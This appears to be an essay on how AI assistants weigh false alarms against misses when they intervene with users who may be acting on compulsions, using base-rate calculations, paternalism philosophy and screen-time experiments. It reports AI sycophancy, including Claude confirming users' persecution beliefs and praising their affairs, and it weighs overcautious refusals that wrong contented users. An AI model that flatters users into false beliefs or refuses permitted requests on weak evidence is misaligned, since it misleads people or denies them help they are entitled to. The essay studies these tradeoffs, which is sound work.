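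Other users in these groups called themselves "pet" or "property" and asked the AI to command them. Some also handed over decisions about money and safety, which is alarming. Others may have been adults enjoying a role, like the woman in the earlier example who likes her husband to tie her up. Sharma and colleagues note that adults sometimes choose relationships in which they give up authority, and say they don't want to pathologize this. But their rating guide gives "I submit to your wisdom completely" as an example of severe authority projection, and an adult enjoying a role could type that sentence as sincerely as someone in trouble.

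### Telling people what they want to hear

In the study's clearest failures, Claude went along with something it should have questioned. Moderate or severe risks of false beliefs usually arose because Claude endorsed what the user already believed, and rarely because it made things up. In one group of conversations, it confirmed over 30 or more exchanges that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting the user. In another, users asked whether their affairs were justified. Claude called their spouses narcissistic or emotionally dead and described the affairs as "choosing authenticity", without asking what the users themselves believed about fidelity.

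A user having an affair may fully endorse it, and it would be a mistake to assume they secretly want to stop. But some of these users were probably more like Owen, with a settled view of marriage that they had temporarily stopped acting on. Claude's answers would have made it easier for them to forget that view.

Users liked this sort of answer. Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings fell well below average when the transcript contained signs, often including regret, that the user had already made a judgment or taken an action against their own values. But users who had come to believe something false still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

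Ratings therefore have the same weakness as Owen's play log. At a quarter to one at night, he would give a thumbs up to an assistant that suggested a winning opening. By breakfast he might wish it had refused, but few people go back to change a rating. A company that trained its assistant on such ratings would mostly teach it to give Owen what he wants at night.

The researchers tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models had this bias. A preference model predicts which of several answers people will prefer, and companies use it to reward an assistant during training. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to get an assistant to take over a user's judgment, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. This didn't make disempowering answers much more or less common, so the preference model was neither pushing Claude toward misses nor correcting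 them.

OpenAI tested ChatGPT's models against its own taxonomy, using more than 1,000 difficult conversations that indicated emotional reliance. It reported that the August 2025 version of GPT-5 followed the taxonomy in 50 percent of them and the October update in 97 percent. OpenAI had picked conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the 50 percent figure doesn't mean that half of all such conversations went badly. Clinicians who reviewed 507 responses also found 42 percent fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from the older GPT-4o.

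However, the 97 percent measures agreement with OpenAI's taxonomy. If the recommended reply to the person who prefers talking to AI is a false alarm, a model that gave that reply every time would still score perfectly. The announcement shows that misses fell, by OpenAI's definition, but it has no matching figure for false alarms, such as how often the new model encouraged real-world connection in people who already had plenty of it.

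Anthropic's post on how it protects users' well-being includes a rare example of the tradeoff between the two errors. The company took real conversations that users had shared with it, in which older versions of Claude might have been sycophantic (too ready to flatter or agree), and had newer models continue them from the middle. The test is hard because a model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them.

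Claude Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately in 10 percent of the conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5 percent and Haiku 4.5 in 37 percent. Anthropic had not limited the test to conversations that had gone wrong, so some may have needed little correction, and the differences between models are more informative than the low scores themselves. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, and found in testing that its pushback could feel excessive to users. It reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5, and thinks this is probably why that model scored lower.

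Better training can still reduce one error without increasing the other equally. In simulated conversations, where one AI model played the user and another graded the result, all three models scored 70 to 85 percent lower for sycophancy than the earlier Opus 4.1. This was true of Opus 4.5 even with its pushback reduced. These scores may not apply to the newer models Anthropic has since released.

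### Scoring both errors at once

Anthropic publishes figures for both kinds of mistake on one subject, suicide and self-harm. It tested three models on messages it had written, some as if from people in clear danger, such as requests for methods of self-harm, and some harmless, such as questions about research on suicide prevention. The models responded appropriately to between 98.6 and 99.3 percent of the dangerous messages and refused at most 0.075 percent of the harmless ones. The refusal rate matters because an assistant could do very well on the dangerous messages by refusing everything.

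Longer conversations were harder, and Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86 percent of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 78 percent, and Opus 4.1 in 56 percent. The graders checked for both refusing too much and revealing too much, but the published score combines the two, so it doesn't show which mistake was more common.

A similar test for strong preferences would be harder to write. A researcher's question about suicide prevention is usually worded differently from a plea for a method, but Ruth and Owen can ask for an opening move in the same words. The test would have to pair one request with two histories and check whether the assistant treated them differently. Counting refusals would miss an assistant that told Ruth to think about her relationship with gaming and then gave her the opening. Anthropic's post reports no test of this kind for gaming, spending or companionship.

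### Breaks required by law

California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human and should take a break. The operator doesn't have to decide whether anyone is dependent on the chatbot. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services for comment, and these went further. They would require a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and would also require providers to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence and to intervene if they found signs of addiction.

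A timer interrupts both Ruth and Owen without anyone having to judge whether they are dependent, and Ruth can dismiss the message and carry on. A duty to assess dependence requires the provider to make that judgment about each user, usually from records that can't distinguish Ruth from Owen. A provider that expects trouble with the regulator for overlooking a user like Owen has a reason to flag Ruth as well.

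## What error rates would be tolerable?

A provider could avoid false alarms like bothering Ruth by never intervening, or misses like failing Owen by intervening with everyone, but any policy in between will produce some of both. If someone is willing to assign a value to each outcome, a short calculation shows how many false alarms to accept.

Suppose an assistant flags the users it takes to be acting on a compulsion and then does something about it, such as suggesting that they stop for the night. The calculation uses five quantities:

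- π, the base rate, is the share of users who really are acting on a compulsion.
- TPR, the true positive rate or detection rate, is the share of those users whom the assistant flags.
- FPR, the false positive rate or false-alarm rate, is the share of all other users whom it flags by mistake.
- B is the benefit of intervening with someone who is acting on a compulsion.
- C is the cost of intervening with someone who isn't.

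Averaged over all users, correct interventions bring a benefit of B·π·TPR, and wrong ones impose a cost of C·(1 − π)·FPR. Intervening pays only if

B·π·TPR > C·(1 − π)·FPR

Dividing both sides by C·(1 − π) gives the highest tolerable false-alarm rate:

FPR < (B/C) · (π/(1 − π)) · TPR

The rule has no separate penalty for misses because it compares intervening with doing nothing, which would miss everyone with a compulsion. When compulsion is rare, π/(1 − π) is close to π, so halving the base rate π roughly halves the tolerable false-alarm rate for an assistant.

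The rule can also be stated in terms of precision, the share of flagged people who have the condition. Intervening does more good than harm overall if precision is higher than C/(B + C), where B is the benefit of a correct intervention and C is the harm of a wrong one. If B and C are equal, more than half of the flags must be correct.

### A million users

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that around 0.15 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment" to it. This estimate doesn't measure compulsion, since some of those people may be happy with the attachment. The table uses it only as an example of a low base rate, applying it to a million users and assuming a detection rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. It then repeats the calculation with a base rate of 2 percent.

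| | Base rate 0.15% | Base rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Users acting on a compulsion | 1,500 | 20,000 |
| Correct flags | 1,350 | 18,000 |
| Wrong flags | 9,985 | 9,800 |
| Precision | about 12% | about 65% |
| Intervening pays if B is more than | 7.4 times C | 0.54 times C |
| Highest tolerable FPR if B equals C | 0.135% | 1.84% |

At the lower base rate, the assistant correctly leaves 99 percent of contented users unflagged, but 88 percent of its flags are wrong. Both columns have nearly the same number of wrong flags. Precision is higher in the second column because there are far more people like Owen to find.

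OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote to its estimates: "To get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives." Recall is the detection rate. OpenAI compares its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. For that disease, a test with a 99 percent detection rate and a 1 percent false-alarm rate would flag about 100 healthy people for every sick one.

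The footnote explains how OpenAI counts rare conversations, where a false positive only makes a statistic too high. But when an assistant treats people differently because of a flag, a false positive harms the person flagged. The footnote doesn't give a maximum tolerable number of false positives. According to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, so the rates in the first column would produce about 1.2 million correct flags and 9 million wrong ones weekly.

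False positives can also distort estimates of the base rate. Suppose a detector with a 90 percent detection rate and a 0.1 percent false-alarm rate flagged 0.15 percent of users. The true share would be about 0.06 percent, and most of the flagged users would be false alarms. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change its figures.

If an assistant with a 1 percent false-alarm rate assessed every user once a week, and its mistakes were unrelated from week to week, it would wrongly flag about 41 percent of contented users at least once in a year. Weekly checks would also give it more chances to notice Owen. In practice it would probably misjudge the same people repeatedly, because habits like Ruth's 35 hours of play recur every week.

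### What existing tests achieve

A 1 percent false-alarm rate would be very good by the standards of addiction questionnaires. In *The diagnostic pitfalls of surveys*, a reply to Billieux and colleagues' article on overpathologizing, Maraz, Király and Demetrovics calculated the precision of two scales. One, a widely used compulsive buying scale, has a detection rate of 89.8 percent and a false-alarm rate of 14.7 percent. With a prevalence of 4.9 percent, only 24 percent of the people it flags would be compulsive buyers. Even that figure depends on how buyers see themselves, because the scale's developers tested it on self-identified compulsive buyers.

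The second scale, for internet addiction, has a detection rate of 80.5 percent and a false-alarm rate of 17.6 percent. Maraz and colleagues combined these with a prevalence of 2.1 percent and got a precision of 8.9 percent. At that precision, B would have to be more than ten times C.

But the prevalence figure came from a population survey that used the same scale. If the scale wrongly flagged 17.6 percent of ordinary people, the survey should have found a rate of at least 17 percent. It found 2.1 percent, so either the survey used a stricter cutoff or the scale wrongly flags a smaller share of ordinary people than of the treatment seekers its developers tested it on. People who seek treatment but don't meet the criteria may still have many symptoms. The 8.9 percent is therefore probably too low, and a provider can't assume error rates measured in one group will hold in another.

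A test's precision depends on the base rate as well as on its error rates. In *Early detection of problematic internet use among university students*, a nine-item questionnaire identified 98.6 percent of the students whom another questionnaire had classed as high-risk, with a false-alarm rate of about 20 percent. About a quarter of the 273 students were in the high-risk group, and the precision was 63 percent. If the base rate were 2 percent, the same error rates would give a precision of about 9 percent.

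Maraz and colleagues think that in medicine it is more reasonable to send 100 people for further tests than to miss one person with a serious disease, which implies that B is roughly a hundred times C. They doubt that this holds for behavioral addictions, because alarming media coverage makes a wrong diagnosis more harmful and can cause needless conflict in families. When a disorder is rare, they recommend using questionnaires to rule it out. This is easy to do accurately, since at a prevalence of 2.1 percent, declaring everybody healthy would be right 97.9 percent of the time.

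### From a question to a refusal

B and C depend on what the assistant does after it flags someone. At a quarter to one it could ask Owen whether he meant to be playing, remind him of the time, recommend something other than another match, or refuse to suggest an opening. For each action, the table gives invented values for B, the benefit to someone like Owen, and C, the harm to someone like Ruth, on a scale where one unwanted question counts as 1. It still assumes a 90 percent detection rate.

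| Action | B | C | Highest tolerable FPR, base rate 0.15% | Highest tolerable FPR, base rate 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 10 | 1 | 1.35% | 18.4% |
| Reminder | 12 | 3 | 0.54% | 7.3% |
| Changed recommendation | 20 | 10 | 0.27% | 3.7% |
| Refusal | 30 | 60 | 0.068% | 0.92% |

With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, asking a question is the only response that does more good than harm at the lower base rate. At the higher base rate, every response except refusing does more good than harm, and changing the recommendation does the most good. A provider could therefore be justified in asking a question but not in refusing, given the same evidence about the user.

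The order depends on the values, and some harms are easy to overlook. Even a question can do harm, because people who reflect on whether they are addicted may come to feel more addicted, and Sharma and colleagues found users accepting Claude's view of their habits as pathological. Suppose one in 20 contented players came to doubt their hobby after an unwanted question, and each case counted as a harm of 40. The average harm from asking a contented player would rise from 1 to 3, and asking would no longer be worthwhile at the lower base rate.

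A refusal may also help Owen less than assumed in the table. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that companies should optimize language models for users' well-being, notes that heavy-handed guidance can provoke reactance, the urge to push back when one's freedom seems threatened. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) warns that overly restrictive replies lead people to disengage or look for workarounds. If half of the people like Owen got the opening from another chatbot, the benefit of refusing would fall to 15 and the tolerable false-alarm rate would halve.

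*Adaptive Capitulation* also objects that existing approaches mostly treat the choice as one between safety and autonomy, and leave the responses between compliance and refusal largely unspecified. Some of those responses can hide the assistant's mistakes. Ruth can dismiss a reminder, which tells the assistant that it may have been wrong, but if it quietly recommends fewer matches, she may never notice and so won't correct it.

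An assistant can also check twice before doing anything drastic. At the lower base rate, 0.15 percent of people are acting on a compulsion, but among those the first check flags, 12 percent are. A second check that confirmed 90 percent of the compulsive people could wrongly confirm about 6 percent of the contented ones and still justify a refusal on the table's values. The first check alone would need a false-alarm rate below 0.068 percent. A second check helps this much only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If both rely on late hours and long sessions, both will probably flag Ruth.

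### Asymmetric paternalism

The economist Colin Camerer and colleagues used a similar calculation in *Regulation for Conservatives* (2003) to decide when a government should protect people from their own mistakes. They call a policy asymmetrically paternalistic if it greatly benefits people who make errors and does little or no harm to people who don't. Automatic enrollment in a retirement plan is a standard example. Someone who would have put off joining for years gains a lot, while someone who doesn't want to join only has to fill in a form.

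Camerer and colleagues support such a policy if

p·B − (1 − p)·C − I + ΔΠ > 0

Here p is the share of people who make the error, B is the benefit to each of them, and C is the cost to each of the others. I is the cost of carrying out the policy, and ΔΠ is the change in companies' profits. For a chatbot company, ΔΠ might be negative, since users who go to bed earlier may spend less.

The first two terms are the earlier rule for a policy that applies to everyone, where TPR and FPR both equal 1. Without a detector, the benefit B must be more than 666 times the cost C at a base rate of 0.15 percent, and more than 49 times C at 2 percent. The imperfect detector in the worked example cut the first figure to 7.4.

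Still, a policy for everyone can have a much lower C, because nobody has to wonder why the assistant singled them out. A timed break reminder, like the one California requires for minors, has to meet this version of the condition. If the reminder benefits each person like Owen by 12, as in the table, it does more good than harm at the lower base rate only if it harms everyone else by less than 0.02 each. A small line of text might stay below that limit, but a message that stops the game until the player answers a question probably wouldn't.

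Camerer and colleagues meant their test to appeal to people who distrust paternalism, since it favors policies that place almost no burden on sensible people. Others would allow more coercion. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, the legal scholar Sunstein explains that supporters of nudges, which steer people but leave them free to choose, think that people who reject a nudge may have good reasons. But he says these supporters might accept mandates and bans if the evidence were very strong. He lists Sarah Conly, Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes as defenders of coercive paternalism, and says that George Loewenstein, one of Camerer's coauthors, now seems to be one too.

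Strong evidence about the average person is a weaker reason for a ban when people value different things. Almost nobody wants trans fats for their own sake, so banning them takes little from anyone. Banning play after midnight would take away something Ruth cares about.

### A wrong that no benefit to others can offset

The analysis so far weighs Owen's gain against Ruth's loss. Many philosophers would object that the assistant has no business overriding Ruth, however many other people it helps. The best-known version of this view is in Feinberg's *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy* (1983), which compares a competent adult to an independent country. On this view, adults are sovereign over choices that mainly affect themselves, and sovereignty is "an all or nothing concept". A single foreign fishing boat violates a country's waters just as a squadron of fighter jets violates its airspace.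 The jets are more serious, but neither the boat's small size nor the value of its catch justifies the intrusion.

One of Feinberg's examples resembles Ruth's case. A hard-working bachelor with no family drinks himself into a stupor every evening, sleeps it off and gets up fresh for work. He neglects no public duty. He could do something better with his evenings, and colleagues who like him may be sad about his drinking, but Feinberg thinks these effects on others are too indirect to justify interfering.

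Feinberg describes four ways of relating a person's right to decide to that person's own good:

1. The right matters only because, and only as far as, it helps people achieve their good.
2. The right and the good always coincide, because interference necessarily does more harm than it prevents.
3. The right is basic, and it outranks the person's good when they conflict.
4. The right and the good are equally basic, and we have to balance them case by case.

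An assistant following the cost-benefit rule could accept the first or the fourth, as long as C included the loss of Ruth's authority over her evening. Feinberg thinks John Stuart Mill wavered between the first two. Mill showed that overriding someone's judgment always does some harm, but he could not show that it always does more harm than it prevents. Feinberg's conception of sovereignty requires the third, under which the size of B is irrelevant. *Feinberg's Anti-Paternalism and the Balancing Strategy* (2005) explains that it doesn't matter whether the harm is large or the coercion needed to prevent it is small.

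Feinberg's argument mainly concerns governments, which can use force. An assistant that refuses to suggest an opening only withholds its own help, and Ruth can still play. *Paternalism and Rights* (Groll, 2018) discusses a similar case, in which Fatima is losing her hearing at loud concerts and ignores her doctors' warnings. Her friend Rob violates her property rights if he hides her car keys to keep her at home, but he seems to violate no right if she needs to borrow his car and he hides his own keys.

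Groll argues that Rob still wrongs Fatima, because competent adults have a right that no one else act solely or overridingly for their good without their authorization. Rob can offer her earplugs or tell her that he is worried, because then he still cares whether she wants his help. He wrongs her when he acts for her good regardless of what she wants. If he hid his keys mainly because he didn't want to play a part in damaging her hearing, the act might not be straightforwardly paternalistic. A company that refused a request for fear of a lawsuit could offer a similar defense, though Ruth would be no better off.

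This view changes the ranking of the actions in the table. Asking Ruth a question leaves the decision with her, so it may wrong nobody, especially if users can turn such questions off. Quietly changing her recommendations did the most good in the calculation at a 2 percent base rate, but it is harder to defend because it takes part of a decision away from her without her knowledge. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI should actively help people flourish, but warns against systems that steer users in opaque ways. It distinguishes "consented guidance", in which people authorize a system to help them act on their higher-order goals, from imposing those goals on them.

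Authorization also explains why an assistant may treat Owen differently. If he has asked it to refuse after ten, refusing doesn't wrong him in Groll's sense. In February 2026, OpenAI announced plans for a feature that would let adults choose someone to be notified when they may need support. Contacting a user's friend without permission would be a serious intrusion, but here the user agrees to it in advance. A wrong notification could still embarrass someone, so the false-alarm rate matters even with consent.

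If the right were absolute and ruled out any risk of wronging Ruth, it would forbid nearly every refusal that Owen had not requested, because an assistant can't guarantee that it will never mistake her for him. Groll holds that overriding a competent adult is always a wrong, but that the right need not be absolute and a serious enough harm might outweigh it. Feinberg offers a different way to limit the right, which is to confine the personal domain to important life decisions and leave out trivial ones such as wearing a seat belt. One late match might then fall outside it, but spending 35 hours a week with most of her friends is arguably one of the important decisions in Ruth's life.

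The U.S. Supreme Court addressed how much risk of error to accept in a much more serious setting in *Addington v. Texas* (1979), in which a mother had asked a court to commit her son indefinitely to a mental hospital. The Texas Supreme Court had accepted a "preponderance of the evidence" standard, which required only that the case for commitment be more likely right than wrong. The U.S. Supreme Court required "clear and convincing" evidence. It reasoned that everyone sometimes behaves in ways that others might take for symptoms, and that "idiosyncratic behavior" can't justify taking away someone's liberty. It also reasoned that the individual should not bear an equal share of the risk of error, because a wrong commitment could hurt the individual far more than the state.

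The Court also declined to require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, the standard used in criminal trials. Psychiatric diagnosis is too uncertain to meet that standard, so people who badly needed treatment would go without it. In the Court's view, leaving a seriously ill person untreated is not clearly better than committing a healthy one.

A standard of proof is roughly a minimum precision. The Court put no number on "clear and convincing", but suppose it meant that at least three flags in four must be correct. This is equivalent to giving a wrong intervention three times the weight of a correct one. The tolerable false-alarm rate would then be 0.045 percent at the lower base rate and 0.61 percent at the higher one, and the detector in the worked example would fail at both. A lower standard may be enough here, because refusing to suggest an opening is much less serious than confining someone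 to a hospital, but at 12 percent precision the detector wouldn't meet even the standard that the Court thought too weak.

### A low average and a high rate for a few

A detector can meet the threshold overall while making most of its mistakes about a small group. In the earlier example of a million users with a base rate of 0.15 percent, the false-alarm rate must be below about 0.135 percent if B equals C. Suppose 2,000 of the contented users have a rare interest that takes up most of their free time, and the detector, which has little data on such people, flags 40 percent of them.

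| Contented users | Number | False-alarm rate | Wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the rare interest | 2,000 | 40% | 800 |
| Everyone else | 996,500 | 0.05% | 498 |
| All | 998,500 | 0.13% | 1,298 |

The assistant makes 1,350 correct flags and 1,298 wrong ones, so by the rule it does slightly more good than harm. People with the rare interest make up 0.2 percent of contented users but receive 62 percent of the wrong flags, which makes them 800 times as likely as other contented users to get a false alarm. If the provider publishes only the 0.13 percent figure, nobody outside the company will know about this disparity.

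Applying the rule to the group alone gives a very different result. If the rare interest is a compulsion no more often than anything else is, about three more people have it and wish they didn't. The assistant would interfere with 800 people to help at most three. To meet the threshold within the group, it could flag no more than two of the 2,000.

The provider could stop flagging anyone who has the interest. This would remove 800 wrong flags but miss three people, which is acceptable under the rule but bad for those three. The provider might do better to find out why the detector misjudges the group. For example, if the detector relies on hours spent, the provider could stop counting hours against people with that interest and rely on what they say about it.

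A higher base rate in the group would make it harder to object to the false alarms just by weighing benefits against harms. Suppose 20 percent of the people with some interest were acting on a compulsion. With B equal to C and 90 percent detection, the rule would allow a false-alarm rate of up to 22.5 percent. More than a fifth of the contented people could face interference mainly because others who share their interest are in trouble. A defender of the rule would say it helps a group that needs help, but on Feinberg's view each contented person would still have a complaint, whatever the group's statistics.

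Which of these is right affects whether and how a provider should use base rates. Ignoring them makes the assistant less accurate, but using them makes Ruth's treatment depend partly on how many people like Owen play the same game. This seems acceptable to me for a question she can ignore, just as a doctor may ask every runner about food.

 For a refusal, the provider should have evidence about Ruth herself.

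### Measuring the errors

All these calculations assume that someone can tell which flags are wrong. OpenAI had clinicians judge whether ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations were desirable, and the clinicians agreed 71 to 77 percent of the time. They were judging replies, so the figure doesn't show how often they would agree about whether a user is dependent.

Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Two clinicians who each approved half of the replies at random would agree 50 percent of the time, and two who each approved 80 percent at random would agree 68 percent. In the second case, 74 percent agreement would be only a little better than chance.

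Suppose clinicians judged users with the same level of agreement, and that their mistakes were independent and equally likely in both directions. Agreement of 74 percent would then mean each clinician was right about 85 percent of the time. A clinician who reviewed the 11,335 flags from the worked example would confirm about 1,150 of the 1,350 correct flags and about 1,500 of the 9,985 wrong ones. The detector's precision would appear to be 23 percent instead of 12 percent. The provider would conclude that B had to be only 3.3 times C, when it actually had to be 7.4 times C.

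More reviewers would help if their mistakes were random. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found that they may not be. Three psychiatrists practiced together for 90 minutes, then rated 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health on eight five-point scales. The reliability scores for the eight scales ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, where anything below 0.40 counts as poor.

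The psychiatrists' disagreements followed a pattern. One mainly asked whether a reply could hurt someone, another whether it would encourage the person to seek help, and the third whether it took account of the person's culture and circumstances. On the scale for explaining the AI's limits, the third gave 92 percent of the replies a 2, because few reminded the user that the reply came from an AI and not a professional. When the first psychiatrist gave a 4 on that scale, the third nearly always gave a 2. Averaging the two scores gives a 3, which matches neither psychiatrist's standard.

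The study had only three raters, and its reliability figures may overstate their disagreement. The first psychiatrist's ratings averaged 4.19 and the third's 3.64, so most replies did fairly well, and this kind of statistic tends to be low when the replies differ little in quality. The raters also disagreed less about replies on substance use and obsessive behavior, the topics closest to compulsion, than about replies on suicide. But clinicians disagree about patients too. Jafari and colleagues cite the DSM-5 field trials, in which chance-corrected agreement on a diagnosis ranged from 0.20 to 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement.

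In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), two clinicians' ratings of the same exchange had a correlation of only 0.41. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) reports that clinicians who held two calibration sessions still concluded that the "ground truth of clinical safety" can be quite subjective. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) is more encouraging. It used experienced clinicians and a rigorous coding process, and its automated ratings matched the clinicians' judgments. Where they differed, the automated judge was usually less willing to call a chatbot's behavior safe. A company that trained an assistant to satisfy such a judge might therefore reduce misses but raise more false alarms.

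Suicide risk is also a matter of clinical expertise, but whether Ruth endorses her evenings depends on her own reflective view, so two clinicians could agree perfectly and both be wrong. A provider could instead ask a sample of users the next day whether they were glad about what the assistant did. The sample would need to include people the assistant had left alone, or the provider would never learn about the misses. Some users would not reply, and the question might influence the answer.

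The sample would also have to be large. To be 95 percent confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.135 percent, a provider would have to check about 2,200 contented users and find no false alarms. A random sample of that size would include only four or five people with the rare interest.

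## What should an assistant do when it cannot tell?

A provider that can't yet measure its error rates still has to decide how its assistant will answer Ruth and Owen. Some responses do fairly little harm to either player even when the assistant can't tell which one is typing. Suppose it is a quarter to one in the morning and the user wants a good opening for another match.

| Response | Ruth | Owen |
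|---|---|---|
| Follow the request | Gets her opening | Gets his opening, plays on and regrets it at breakfast |
| Ask one neutral question | Answers in a second and gets her opening | Probably says he wants another match, but sometimes stops |
| Offer a limit the user can set | Declines | May accept, especially if the offer comes in the daytime |
| Hold the user to a limit set earlier | Has set no limit, so gets her opening | Meets the obstacle he asked for |
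| Raise a concern once, then drop it | Disagrees and hears no more about it | May act on it, and otherwise keeps getting help |

Following the request is a reasonable default when the assistant knows nothing else about the user. This default fails Owen, but no more than a printed strategy guide would. It is much harder to defend once he has told the assistant that he wants to stop playing at night, because the assistant would then be ignoring the best evidence it has.

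A question is neutral only if both answers are equally easy to give. "Another match, or is that it for tonight?" is neutral, while "Do you think you've been playing too much?" implies that the user has a problem. The assistant should raise a concern only if it has some basis in what the user has said. If Owen mentions a written warning for lateness, the assistant can point out that another late night may put his job at risk. Ruth's hours alone would not justify such a remark. Once the user has answered, repeating the concern pressures them without telling them anything new.

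Of these options, only a limit that Owen chose earlier can hold him back at midnight without the assistant guessing what he wants. Such limits are useful only if people want them and keep them.

### An experiment with optional limits

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports an experiment that ran from March to July 2020. The final sample was 1,933 American Android users aged 18 to 64, recruited through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not mention phone use. They installed an app called Phone Dashboard that recorded their screen time. The experiment focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for an average of 153 minutes a day at the start.

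Allcott and colleagues gave a randomly chosen 60 percent of participants a tool for limiting their app use. They could set a daily limit for each app, and any change took effect the next day. When they reached a limit, the tool closed the app. Some participants could get more time immediately, others had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and the rest could not extend their limits at all. Setting limits was optional and unpaid, but the surveys guided people through setting limits that matched the use they considered ideal.

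About 89 percent of people with the tool set a limit low enough to have reduced their earlier use, and 78 percent still had such a limit more than three weeks after the last survey. Over 12 weeks, people with the tool spent 22 minutes (16 percent) less per day on the six kinds of app than people without it. About half of that time went to other apps on their phones. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks. They also reported fewer signs of addiction, though their overall well-being did not clearly improve.

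The experiment directly measured the fall of 22 minutes, but the paper's best-known figure, that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use, comes from a model. In the model, people have a self-control problem if they use an app more than they would have chosen in advance. Allcott and colleagues assumed that the tool removed all this excess, so they measured the excess by the tool's effect in its first three weeks, 24.3 minutes a day.

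They then allowed for habit, since using an app more now can make people want it more later. To measure this, they paid a random quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day during those weeks. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the next three weeks and 12 minutes lower in the three after that.

The model represents habit as a stock built up by past use. A share ρ of the stock carries over from one three-week period to the next, and each unit adds λ to current use. The three falls imply that ρ is about 0.30 and λ about 1.15. If someone permanently used the apps for one extra minute a day, the resulting habit would add λρ/(1 − ρ), or about 0.49 minutes. That added use would strengthen the habit further, and the total increase would come to 1/(1 − 0.49), or about 1.96 minutes. Multiplying 24.3 by 1.96 gives about 48 minutes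 a day, which is 31 percent of 153.

Assuming that the tool removed all the excess is cautious, because many people could override their limits. But under the model, the tool's effect should grow as old habits fade, and in the experiment it shrank slightly. The 31 percent figure is therefore less certain than the 16 percent figure. The participants were also volunteers, and the study took place early in the pandemic.

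People vary widely around this average. In a policy brief, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. An assistant that assumed a third of each person's use was unwanted would be wrong about most people.

### Limits that work and limits that backfire

Later experiments suggest that the design of a limit matters a lot. Nesi's *Are screen time limits backfiring?* describes ten experiments by Silverman, Srna and Etkin (2023). In most of them, setting a limit increased the time people spent on an activity. For example, participants divided about five minutes between browsing Pinterest and a dull paid task. Those who set a limit seemed to treat it as time they were free to use, and only very low limits reduced their browsing. These limits were reminders that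 people could ignore, and five minutes in a study is very different from a nightly habit. Still, if an assistant suggested a six-hour limit to Owen, who plays for five hours, he might feel entitled to play for six.

Users frustrated by stricter limits may abandon them. *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) tested a compromise with 46 people who wanted to change how they used YouTube. Participants used three versions of a viewing app for a week each. One opened with recommendations, another with a search box, and the third let users switch between the two. The switchable version gave people a greater sense of control and satisfaction, and fit their goals better. In a separate survey of 606 YouTube users, about half of the goals people mentioned concerned what they watched, and a third concerned how much. Owen might similarly prefer a limit on matches after ten to a limit on his weekly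 hours.

A short wait may be enough to interrupt a habit. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) cites a field experiment in which 280 people used One Sec, an app that made them wait briefly before opening other apps and let them turn back. They opened those apps 57 percent less often over six weeks. Limits can also have side effects. In *From Distraction to Dedication*, Aksoy, Lusher and Carrell (2025) studied university students who used an app that rewarded them for staying off their phones in class. Their focus and attendance improved, but they spent less time studying outside class.

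### What choosing a limit shows

Choosing a limit is better evidence of a disowned desire than long hours are because, as John explains in *When Commitment Fails*, people who commit themselves give up some flexibility. Ruth would gain nothing in return, but Owen has a reason to give it up because he expects to want something at midnight that he doesn't want now.

Suppose an assistant offered everyone a limit, and 60 percent of people like Owen accepted it but only 6 percent of people like Ruth did. Knowing that a person accepted would then make the odds that they disown the desire ten times as high. If 2 percent of all users disown it, about 17 percent of those who accepted would, so most would still be contented players. This is less of a problem than a wrong flag from a detector, because the contented players who set limits chose them.

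Real offers may be less informative. Carrera, Royer and colleagues found in *Who Chooses Commitment?* that about half of the people who accepted contracts to go to the gym more also accepted contracts to go less. It is hard to see why one person would need both. Some may have misunderstood the offer or felt expected to say yes. Accepting a contract also had little association with measures of self-control problems.

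Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept their limits for weeks, and that people who set tighter limits also tended to report more signs of addiction and a stronger wish to cut down. But 42 percent of participants had said at the start that they used their phones the right amount. If 89 percent of people with the tool set a meaningful limit, roughly 30 percent or more must have set one despite being content with their phone use. Some of them may have been happy with their use overall but wanted to spend less time on Facebook. An assistant should therefore give more weight to a limit someone has kept for a month than to one they accepted a minute ago.

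### When asking first is worthwhile

Suppose an assistant is about to refuse some users and could ask them first whether they want its help. Asking causes a small annoyance, *a*, to everyone it asks. A share *w* of them would otherwise have been refused wrongly, at a cost of *C* each. If contented users answer clearly and the assistant accepts their answers, asking first is better than refusing immediately when

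w·C > a

The table used earlier to work out tolerable error rates gave an unwanted question a value of 1 and a wrongful refusal a value of 60. With those values, asking is worthwhile if more than one in 60 of the people asked would otherwise be wrongly refused.

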